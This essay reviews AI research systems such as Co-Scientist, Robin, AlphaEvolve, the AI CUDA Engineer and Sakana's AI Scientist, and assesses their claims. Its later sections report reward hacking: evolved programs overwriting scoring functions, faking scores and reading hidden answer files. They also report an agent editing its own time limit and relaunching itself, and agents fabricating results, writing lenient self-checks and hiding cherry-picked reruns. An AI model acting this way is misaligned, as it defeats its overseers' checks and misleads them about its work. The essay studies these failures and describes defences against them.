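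The BBC's report, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Cracks Superbug Problem In Two Days That Took Scientists Years*, stressed that the hypothesis was unique to the team and that nobody had shared it. This was true of the full hypothesis, but the report left out that the team had published a paper in 2023 describing how cf-PICIs take tails from phages, and had included it in the material they gave Co-Scientist. Gerard argued that the system had therefore started with a version of the answer.

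When the 2023 paper was written, the researchers thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell, which explains how it reaches so many species. Co-Scientist may have made this step by combining scattered evidence, or it may simply have missed the limit that the researchers had assumed. One correct answer isn't enough to determine which happened.

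Penadés conceded much of the criticism in his reply. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he said, and the system had put the pieces together. He is a Co-Scientist author, so he isn't neutral, but his description seems fair. Many good hypotheses come from combining published facts, and this one had taken experts years to reach.

The claim that software did years of work in two days is much less fair. Most of those years went into experiments, and Co-Scientist did none. It also received a well-chosen question, which Penadés's team had to work out for themselves. Asking how cf-PICIs spread between species, with the tail paper attached, points towards an explanation involving tails.

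This one case is encouraging but limited evidence that the tournament works. The system ranked the correct hypothesis first among several plausible ones, without access to the experimental results. Repeating the test on a hundred finished but unpublished studies, including some where the obvious answer was wrong, would show how often highly rated hypotheses are correct.

### Robin, which also reads the data

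Robin also ranks hypotheses with a model judge, but it then analyses the experimental results and uses them to propose more hypotheses. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness.

Given only the name of the disease, Robin used 151 papers to propose ten disease mechanisms, each with a laboratory test that could measure a drug's effect on it. The judge ranked the mechanisms, and the top one concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye. These cells swallow worn-out parts of the eye's light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis, and do so less well in people with the disease. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 drugs that might increase phagocytosis, and the judge ranked those drugs.

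Robin's ranking rests on nearly the same mathematics as Elo. It gives each hypothesis a strength s, and the chance that A beats B is

sₐ / (sₐ + s_b).

If s is 10^(rating/400), this is the Elo formula. But Robin collects all the results before finding the strengths that fit them best, so the order of the matches doesn't matter. Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs. Robin judges a random 300 of them, which gives each drug 20 comparisons on average.

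FutureHouse also used different models to write and judge hypotheses. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote them, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared them. This makes the writer and judge less likely to share the same mistake, although models from different companies learn from much of the same text. To bring the judge's choices closer to human preferences, experts compared pairs of Robin's hypotheses, and a third model turned their choices into instructions for the judge.

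On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. Chance would give about 3.3 for a list of 30. Some of this agreement was built in, because the experts' choices had shaped the judge's instructions. The judge was also more consistent than the experts. When shown the same pair again, it made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Ghareeb and colleagues rightly present the judge's consistency as a strength, but the experts' inconsistency makes matching them an undemanding test. That inconsistency may also mean that the written case for each drug gives little basis for choosing between them.

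So the data matter more than the ranking. The researchers tested the top five candidates (ten, according to FutureHouse's announcement) on cells in the laboratory. One of them, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin suggested measuring which genes became more or less active in treated cells, and the team found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. Robin also proposed a second set of drugs. Ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, performed best of the ten that the team tested.

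A separate agent called Finch did most of the data analysis. For the cell tests, it drew boundaries on plots to separate single living cells from debris and dead cells, then measured how brightly those cells glowed from the fluorescent beads they had swallowed. Scientists differ in where they draw these boundaries, and Finch's boundaries also vary from run to run. Robin can therefore start ten separate analyses of the same data and look for findings that appear in most of them.

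Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human scientist analyzing the data calculated a 1.75-fold increase. The scientist also subtracted background glow, but Ghareeb and colleagues write that this glow was minimal, so it doesn't seem to explain the difference. It is also uncertain how ripasudil compares with Y-27632, because the cells received ripasudil at five times the concentration. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to test other doses before saying which drug is more effective.

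Critics also questioned how new the idea was. Other scientists had suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease, and Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in this kind of cell. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White of FutureHouse welcomed comments that the idea was "obvious in retrospect" as a sign that people believed it. The team said that, as far as they knew, nobody had proposed ROCK blockers for the dry form, but agreed that this was not as big a leap as AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised expert Go players in 2016. Like the cf-PICI hypothesis, the idea combined facts that had already been published.

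A 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) adds that the *Nature* version includes tests in primary human cells, which are taken from tissue instead of a long-established cell line. It also describes a less obvious proposal to increase phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm with KL001, an experimental drug. Nobody has yet tested either drug as a treatment in patients with the dry form of the disease.

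The first version of Robin was an agent that could call its tools in any order. It almost always called them in the same order, so the researchers replaced it with a fixed notebook of code, which was more stable and easier to use. Finch stayed an agent because data analysis varies too much to script in advance.

### The work that people did

*Nature* accompanied the two papers with an editorial titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". According to Nature Asia, both teams emphasise that they built their systems to work with researchers and that a scientist would always be in the loop.

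Rodriques and colleagues sound bolder in FutureHouse's own announcement, where they write that people carried out the physical experiments but that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". Details in the preprint make this hard to accept in full. People chose the disease and decided how many candidates to test. Domain experts wrote the prompts that Finch depends on for reliable results, and a person did the first stage of processing the genetic data. Robin's experimental outlines weren't precise enough to follow at the bench, so scientists had to turn them into working protocols.

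One of those decisions changed what the experiment measured. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of the eye's light sensors, the material they clear away in a living eye. The team used particles made from *E. coli* instead because they were easier to get. That was sensible for a first screen, but a drug that helps cells swallow bacterial particles might not help them clear light-sensor fragments. Someone who knows the biology has to consider this when deciding what to test next.

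## Programs that exploit their evaluator

An evaluator program, like Robin's test with bacterial particles, may measure something slightly different from what people want. Evolutionary search makes such gaps more dangerous because it tries thousands of programs and keeps the ones that score best, whatever the reason for their scores.

When an evaluator measures a 20% speedup in a matrix multiplication kernel, the result could come from a real advance, overfitting or reward hacking. A real advance carries over to everyday work. An overfitted program multiplies matrices correctly but suits the shapes in the test better than other shapes. A program that is reward hacking might return a stored answer instead of multiplying anything.

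A held-out test can distinguish a real advance from overfitting, but it may miss reward hacking because it usually uses the same scoring code as the original evaluation. For example, a program that interferes with the timer will look fast on any matrix. Some researchers use one name for both problems. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) defines reward hacking as a gain on an imperfect measure without a matching gain in the intended goal, which also covers overfitting. The distinction is useful because more varied tests reduce overfitting, while fixing reward hacking usually requires changing the evaluator.

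### Why selection finds flaws

Imagine that an evaluator has a bug, and that one in every 1,000 programs the model writes happens to trigger it. An engineer who asks for a single program has a 0.1% chance of seeing the bug. For a search that samples 3,000 programs, the chance that at least one of them triggers it is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If a bug in the evaluator gives a program a higher score than any legitimate program can reach, the search will return that program as its winner, even if the model never aimed at the bug. Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the same is true of optimisation in general, because keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to favour those that exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

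Even plain repeated sampling leaves plenty of room for this. Wahi cites a bound on how far choosing the best of n samples can shift a model's outputs from its usual ones:

shift ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The shift is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For 3,000 samples, the limit is about 7.0. Making a one-in-1,000 event certain takes a shift of log 1,000, or about 6.9, so the limit would barely restrain the search in this example.

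An archive can make a rare bug common. If a buggy program gets the top score, later candidates are likely to build on it.

Random measurement errors have a milder effect. If 1,000 kernels run at the same speed and each timing has a random error of about 1%, the kernel with the best timing will appear about 3% faster than average. Timing it again would remove most of this apparent advantage. An error that adds the same amount to every score does no harm because it doesn't change the ranking.

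### An audit of benchmark evaluators

Farahbakhsh and colleagues found several flaws while adapting evaluators from earlier work for AgentDiscover. They describe recurring patterns and don't claim to have found every flaw.

Some evaluators never checked that an output was valid. The LLM-SQL task is to reorder the rows of a table before a language model reads them. The model can reuse earlier work when a row begins the same way as the one before, so a good order puts similar rows together. But the evaluator didn't check that the output contained the original rows. One candidate discarded the table, returned the same long row over and over, and scored 0.994, while the best valid reordering scored 0.737. On a signal-processing task, a candidate that returned only two data points scored 0.926. The researchers now compare each output's shape, contents and completeness with the task's own data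 before scoring it.

This repair didn't fix the signal-processing metric, which rewards smoothness so strongly that an oversmoothed answer can beat the true signal's score of 0.727. The researchers left the metric alone to keep their scores comparable with earlier ones. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a higher score on this task still doesn't guarantee a better answer.

Other evaluators let candidates affect their own scores, because the candidates' code ran in the same process as the scoring code. One candidate replaced the function that measures correlation with one that always returned a billion, and received a score of 200 million. Another printed a score of a billion and exited, and the evaluator accepted it. Some candidates could return their answers in a Python format called pickle, which can run hidden code when another program opens it. The researchers now run the candidate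 and the scoring code in separate processes, and accept only the candidate's proposed solution as plain data.

The last group of flaws leaked hidden data. In a load-balancing task called EPLB, a program has to plan for a workload it hasn't seen. The search agent couldn't open the file of future workloads, but the programs it submitted could when they ran. Programs that did so raised the balance score from 0.25 to 0.44. Blocking suspicious keywords didn't help, because a program can build the file's path from pieces.

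Another exploit on the same task developed over more than one program. Candidates printed their inputs, and the server returned the printout to the agent as feedback. Every evaluation used the same workloads in the same order, so later candidates could contain the answers. The score reached 0.201, compared with 0.153 for the best legitimate program. Printing inputs looks like ordinary debugging, so a reviewer checking one candidate at a time could easily miss the first step. The researchers now give candidates only the public inputs and withhold printed output and error messages from the agent.

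### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's chips. The company said these kernels could run 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch, a machine learning library. Outside users soon tested the kernels. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to a news story reposted as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*.

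The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that another user examined the kernels and found that some had avoided the correctness check. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". A correctness check of this kind compares a kernel's output with a reference answer. If that answer is still in the chip's memory, a kernel can return it and pass without calculating anything, which also makes the kernel very fast.

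Sakana AI's researchers then looked more closely at the benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran an evolutionary search on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public set of neural network operations, and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. This fell to 1.49 times after they removed the tasks with known weaknesses. On some of the removed tasks, every correct output was so close to zero that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer. On others, the output hardly changed when the input did, so a kernel could ignore its input and still pass.

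Many of the removed tasks instead had a slow baseline. For example, one task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. The PyTorch baseline carried out the full multiplication, zeros included. The evolved kernel only multiplied each row by one number and ran 51 times faster. This method is mathematically sound, although Lange and colleagues list the kernel as cheating. The speed-up is misleading because an engineer could have removed the wasted work from the baseline without writing a kernel. So the drop from 3.13 to 1.49 reflects slow baselines as well as reward hacking. It also depends on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgment of which baselines were inefficient.

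The researchers' replacement benchmark tests kernels on several input sizes and starting conditions and measures their speed in more than one way. The researchers also use language models to screen kernels before running them. On a small test set, these models judged 82% of kernels correctly for compilation errors, 80% for memory errors and 73% for numerical errors. Screening is accurate enough to save time on the chips but can't replace running the kernels.

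### Loopholes in mathematical checks

Even simple mathematical evaluators can have loopholes. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. Some problems need a function that never goes below zero, but a simple evaluator checks this only at a finite number of points, so a function can dip below zero between them and still pass. Other loopholes appeared when an evaluator depended on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

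In a blog post about the same experiments, copied online as *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao called AlphaEvolve "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the team's checking code. In one problem, the goal was to find a polygon in which each corner is the same distance from four other corners. The first version of the checker accepted distances that were only approximately equal. A program can exploit that tolerance by placing several corners almost on top of one another, so that their distances from any other corner are nearly the same.

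Stricter checking doesn't solve every problem of this kind. Georgiev and colleagues also found that the search sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions. These can be valid, so the mathematicians had to design scores that favoured more interesting ones.

### Overfitting to contest tests

Pelleriti and colleagues rescored evolved programs on private tests from AtCoder, a programming contest site, and found that the contest predicted overfitting better than the system that evolved the program did. On the contest ahc027, for example, three of the four systems did worse on the private tests. OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 rating points over its starting program on ahc024 but lost 1,995 on ahc046. ShinkaEvolve's final program lost 1,610 points on ahc024, although its public score had risen.

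In nine of the 30 comparisons, the program improved on both the public and the private tests. In the other 21, it improved on the public tests but not on the private ones. Its private score fell in nine of these and didn't change in 12. Only three of the drops were larger than 200 points, and some were just a few points, so the extreme cases are not typical.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found a similar pattern across thousands of agent runs. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the public score without improving the result on held-out tasks, compared with 46.8% on a set of AtCoder problems. The overall rate rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. The study counts all of these as reward hacking, but some are probably ordinary overfitting, since comparing public and held-out scores doesn't distinguish the two. Either way, a longer search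 needs more checking, because a larger share of its apparent progress may be false.

### What each defence leaves uncovered

No single defence covers all of these failures.

| Defence | What it prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate processes** | Programs that change the scoring code or invent a score | Invalid outputs that the scoring code accepts |
| **Validity checks** | Outputs that break the written rules | Rules that nobody wrote down |
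| **Held-out tests** | Overfitting and memorised answers | Flaws shared by the search and the held-out test |
| **Exact arithmetic** | Answers that pass only because of rounding or tolerances | A score that measures the wrong thing |
| **Formal proof** | General claims that hold only for the tested cases | A theorem that differs from the intended one |

The LLM-SQL candidate that repeated a row shows why several safeguards are necessary. It scored 0.994 without touching the scoring code, so running it in a separate process wouldn't have lowered its score. A held-out table wouldn't have helped either, because repeating a row works equally well on any table. Only a check that the output contained the original rows would have caught it.

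Held-out tests also lose their value with repeated use. If engineers run a search 50 times and choose the program with the best held-out score, they have used the held-out tests for selection. They would need a third set of tests for an unbiased estimate of the program's performance.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve customers, suggests searching candidates for forbidden functions, running each program twice on the same input, and checking for programs that finish in microseconds, since these have probably stored the answer. It also recommends fixed random seeds, so that every candidate faces the same test cases. This makes comparisons fairer but lets programs overfit to those cases, so users should also follow the guide's advice to validate the winning programs on held-out data.

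Exact arithmetic, where it applies, rules out answers that are only nearly correct. AlphaEvolve's method for 4×4 matrices, for example, passed 4,096 exact checks. But checking some cases exactly doesn't prove that the rest are correct. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another study that used AlphaEvolve, stresses that the system finds patterns on a finite set of tests. Mathematicians still have to prove that a pattern holds in general.

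Formal proof can close that gap. In Georgiev and colleagues' 2025 work, AlphaProof could produce a computer-checked proof only when the argument was fairly simple and its steps were already in the proof library. The proof code in OpenAI's October 2026 release shows that this is much less of a limit now. But a proof checker confirms only the statement it receives, so someone still has to check that it is the statement they meant to prove. A proof could establish that a kernel's output is correct, but engineers would still need to measure the kernel's speed.

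A mistake in the score can get past several defences. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which an agent chooses a problem and writes the evaluator. The system tests the evaluator on cases with known answers, a second agent tries to fool the evaluator, and a third checks the final result without seeing it. One run looked for sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list in order. Fewer comparisons are better, but the first agent entered the scoring range backwards, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, while the record, with 180, scored 0.455.

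The evaluator rejected all 23 attempts to fool it, and none of the other checks caught the error either. Those checks tested whether the evaluator accepted valid networks, but not whether it gave better networks higher scores. The search didn't find a network that beat the record, so the error did no damage this time. Ganesan suggests adding a simple check that a known better solution gets a higher score.

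Fixing one flaw in an evaluator can also leave another for agents to exploit. Ganesan's agents searched telescope data for transits, the small dips in a star's light when a planet passes in front of it. At first, they submitted dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a planet can't block more than 100% of a star's light. After Ganesan added physical limits, an agent found that the new scoring rules didn't cap the number of events seen only once or twice, and submitted 279 of them. The next version required an event to be seen at least three times.

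*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that this pattern is structural because an evaluator can monitor only some of what people care about. The argument fits planet hunting, where no short list of rules defines a convincing signal. It fits matrix multiplication much less well, because the 4,096 checks cover everything that makes a method correct.

### Fixed loops, agents and other optimisers

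Reward hacking occurs in several kinds of systems. AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer exploited their evaluators while running loops that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, and the agents in AgentDiscover and the Infinity Machine did so while directing more of their own work.

Exploits also appear in systems that have no archive or agent. *Kevin* (2025) trains a model to write CUDA kernels with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A small model often copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. The researchers explain that when a model can't solve a task legitimately, hacked answers may be the only ones that earn a reward, so training reinforces them. A larger model rewrote the easy operations and left the computationally heavy ones in PyTorch, until the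 researchers stopped rewarding any answer that used PyTorch's operations.

Optimising a prompt can also exploit the evaluator. Wahi describes a new prompt that raised a system's pass rate with a model judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

Programs exploit their evaluator because the search selects for a flawed score, but the type of system affects how quickly it finds the flaw. A fixed loop can find one by trying many programs, even if the model never sees the evaluator's code. An agent can read files, run experiments and work out where the evaluator is lenient. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that this makes loopholes a particularly serious problem in tests of agents.

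Ganesan's agents usually needed only one round of proposals to exploit a lenient scorer. In one contest to build the smallest neural network that can add 10-digit numbers, an agent got its count down to one parameter in two and a half minutes by turning four of the network's five parameters into constants in the code, which the scorer didn't count. In 39 runs, an agent's proposal scored higher than the one it started from, but scoring flaws accounted for all or part of the gain in eight of them. In two of the four incidents, the agents described the loophole in their own reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores.

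None of these experiments gave a fixed loop and an agent the same flawed evaluator and counted how often each exploited it, so they can't show which is more prone to reward hacking overall. Isolation matters for both, because a fixed loop also runs code that a model wrote. A program from AlphaEvolve could read an exposed answer file just as one from AgentDiscover could.

An agent's tendency to exploit its evaluator can also change. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes a search that repeatedly rewrote an agent's harness. The agent worked to improve one score, and the search used a separate score to choose which harnesses to keep. Later versions of the agent hacked the reward less often on kernel tasks that weren't used for selection. The experiment doesn't show which changes to the harness were responsible.

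## Errors and overstated claims in the work of research agents

If an engineer suspects that a kernel scored well only because of a flaw in its evaluator, they can fix the evaluator and run the kernel again. No automatic test can settle whether a paper's research question is sensible or whether its experiments support its conclusions. To measure how often agents make these mistakes, people have to read the agents' papers, code and logs, or write detailed requirements for a model judge to check.

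### Crashes, old ideas and missing figures

In 2025 Joeran Beel and colleagues published *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, an independent test of the 2024 version. Coding errors stopped 42% of the system's experiments, and some of the others gave misleading results. Similarly, when the developers ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 73 of 154 ideas never became finished papers.

The system's novelty check also classed well-known ideas as new, including micro-batching, which splits each batch of training examples into smaller pieces. The manuscripts cited a median of five works, mostly old ones. Some had missing figures, repeated sections or placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here", and some contained made-up numbers. Beel and colleagues compared the quality to that of a rushed undergraduate paper, though each manuscript cost only $6 to $15 and took about three and a half hours of a person's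 time.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* lists similar common failures in the system it presents, including underdeveloped ideas, code that doesn't correctly implement the main idea, and inaccurate citations.

### The edited time limit

The 2024 system also interfered with the limits on its own experiments. Sakana AI's researchers reported that in one run it wrote code that relaunched its own script, so new copies kept starting until someone stopped them. In another, it saved a copy of the network after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments ran past their time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

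The researchers called this creative, but warned that an AI system that bypasses its experimenters' constraints raises safety concerns. They had run the system with little isolation from the rest of the computer, and recommended running it in a container with restricted internet access and limited storage. Having few restrictions had sometimes helped. When the researchers forgot to create a folder for the system's results, it noticed and fixed the problem.

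A coding model that receives a timeout error and can edit the relevant file may simply make the shortest change that removes the error, so the incident doesn't show that the system wanted more time. Either way, a limit that the system can edit doesn't reliably constrain it.

### Faults that a finished paper can hide

A reader can spot a missing figure at a glance, but other faults leave no trace in the manuscript. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a 2025 paper, Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah looked for four of them in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2:

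- poor benchmark choice, such as testing a method only on datasets that are easy or happen to suit it
- data leakage, when information from the test data reaches the system during development
- metric misuse, such as judging a method by a measure that doesn't fit the question
- selective reporting, when a system tries several variants, looks at their test results and presents the best as if it had planned to use that one all along

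Selective reporting can make a useless method look good even when every reported number is correct. If a system tries 20 useless variants, each with a 5% chance of passing a significance test by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A reviewer who reads only about that variant can't tell that the system tried 19 others.

Luo and colleagues ran a controlled experiment for each fault and found several, of varying severity, in the two systems. Checking the logs and code detected the faults far more effectively than reading the paper alone, so they recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research. The reviewers of the AI Scientist's successful workshop paper, for example, saw only the manuscript, while the system's developers found the duplicated test questions by examining the code.

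### Papers that contradict their own records

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked papers against code and logs on a larger scale in *Into the Unknown*. They worked with ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists chose 15 papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, proposed an unpublished follow-up to each, and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. About half the follow-ups have no single number to improve. For example, the goal of one is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails.

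Nine agents each wrote all 15 follow-up papers, 135 in total. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions the follow-up had to meet. The agents had internet access and no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them for up to five rounds if their work was incomplete. A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, then assessed each paper four times.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, which tests for fabrication and unverifiable claims. The text didn't match the code in 90 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 included claims of work that the agent had never completed. Lee and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which roughly 80% of the coding-agent tasks had fabricated or invalid results.

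The score of zero out of 135 understates the quality of the papers, because a paper failed if it missed a single requirement. An agent that met each of 20 independent requirements 95% of the time would meet all 20 only 36% of the time. Some requirements concerned record-keeping, such as saving a timestamped plan before running the evaluation, and 128 papers lacked some required file or record. But even when meeting 90% of the requirements was enough, the best agent met the scientists' criteria for success on only four of its 15 papers.

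Using GPT-6 Astra as the judge is a weakness because it also wrote the highest-scoring papers. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) similarly objects that the AI Scientist's model reviewer shares the biases of the model that wrote the paper. The detailed conditions reduce this problem by making GPT-6 Astra look for particular evidence instead of giving an overall impression. Claude Opus 5 drafted the conditions from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits.

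The researchers also read the full records of 64 attempts themselves. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then built a completion checker from the launch script's list. The checker showed 41 of 41 runs as finished, although four of the planned runs had never started. Later reviews relied on the same checker, so they also missed the omitted runs.

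In 34 attempts, the agent noticed an unmet requirement but wrote about the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. In 21, it replaced the assigned work with something smaller or easier. More time didn't seem to help. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the longest median run, at 19.5 hours, but was among the weakest agents. A given agent's longer runs were also no better than its shorter ones.

### Good engineering and poor research

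In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents with what they call shadow evaluations. An agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the judges have already spent months on the question, so they know the subject well enough to recognise a weak experiment.

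They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a tabular foundation model, which makes predictions from tables, have changed from the data it started with. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model calls, web access and credit for renting GPUs.

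The agents did all the engineering without human help, except for one bug in the harness. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 study collaborators who answered, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The researchers nevertheless rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the paper on changing data scored 1. The researchers thought the agents had begun with reasonable ideas, similar to what the researchers had first tried themselves. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon.

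The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", because a few failed attempts can't show that every other attempt would fail.

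The agent's own reviewer, a separate model that saw only the finished paper, had also pointed out that six hand-designed statistics couldn't establish a general negative result. It never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers harder to read and left the experiments just as weak. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

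Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the AI reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about these two papers. Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Assistant models invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. This is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' results, in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed the integrity check on all 15 papers. The harness may explain part of the difference, since Kirgis and colleagues told the main agent to check its assistants' work. The standards also differed. Checking a long list of integrity conditions can reveal small mismatches between paper and code that a person looking for deception might ignore.

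Two papers are a small sample, and the judges knew that an AI system had written them. The judges may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team discloses that its members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Their 12 collaborators, whose views varied more, had estimated the chance of at least a "weak accept" at a median of 30%, so rejection was more likely but not certain.

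The setup may have encouraged one of the failures, since the agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had no answer. Changing the model and harness made little difference. When the researchers gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, it found a real dataset that had changed over time, which was an improvement. But its experiments were still too small, and it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it began to scale up a candidate solution.

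### Claims that go beyond the results

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its past mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each received 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and a strong existing method to improve on.

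GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when scores are compared after similar amounts of time. A more generous calculation gives 35%, but Sol's method slowed training considerably. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. According to Owen and Bye, Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best, which can raise a score through luck alone. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that the only purpose of its reruns was "to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the reruns out of its write-up altogether, while Fable 5 gave them a brief mention.

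The reruns exploited the score much as the programs in the previous section did. Their write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on. Most of the individual statements were true, so a reader would have had to examine the experiments to learn that the method was unhelpful or already existed.

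The low scores are weaker evidence than the misleading write-ups. Epoch AI has so far compared the models with only one human method, a successful one, and many human researchers given the same 3,000 hours would probably not have matched it either. But a researcher who finds no improvement can still say so, and both models had the information they needed to do that.

Newer models didn't match the SDPO paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but its write-up didn't mention SDPO or say that the method was based on earlier work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Having good ideas is therefore not the only bottleneck, because these models also struggled to implement one they already knew.

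### Why shorter tasks go better

OpenAI's own figures look much better. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, the company estimated that its agents had finished, without further help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

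These results are compatible with the failures above because OpenAI's staff had already chosen the tasks. Someone who asks an agent why a training run has slowed down has a clear goal and can tell fairly quickly whether the answer is useful. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves which experiments would answer a question that had taken people months.

Errors also compound over a longer project. If a study consisted of five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent would complete all five only about 2% of the time. In practice, a researcher can correct a bad result before the next task depends on it. This makes the agents far more useful in a laboratory than the calculation suggests, but it also means that a person is doing part of the research.

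Epoch AI found that models performed at a similar middling level on its own staff's regular work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% when judged by the standards for human work. In a smaller trial in February, AI had failed every task. These models can therefore plan a study, but a plan that satisfies most of a checklist can still contain a mistake that ruins the study.

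### What newer models have improved

Crashes, which stopped many of the first AI Scientist's experiments, are now a much smaller problem. False reports are also becoming rarer. Lee and colleagues compared two pairs of older and newer models, with 15 papers written by each model, and counted fewer false reports from the newer model in each pair.

| Papers with this fault | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
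|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claimed work that was never completed** | 11 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| **Numbers contradicted the evidence** | 14 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **Text didn't match the code** | 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Used held-out data in development** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Missed the scientist's targets** | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its own figures need some caution, but that doesn't explain why Claude Opus 5.5 described its work much more accurately than Opus 5 did. Opus 5.5 still missed the targets just as often as Opus 5 (last row). The samples are small, and some targets may be impossible to reach, since nobody had tried these follow-ups before.

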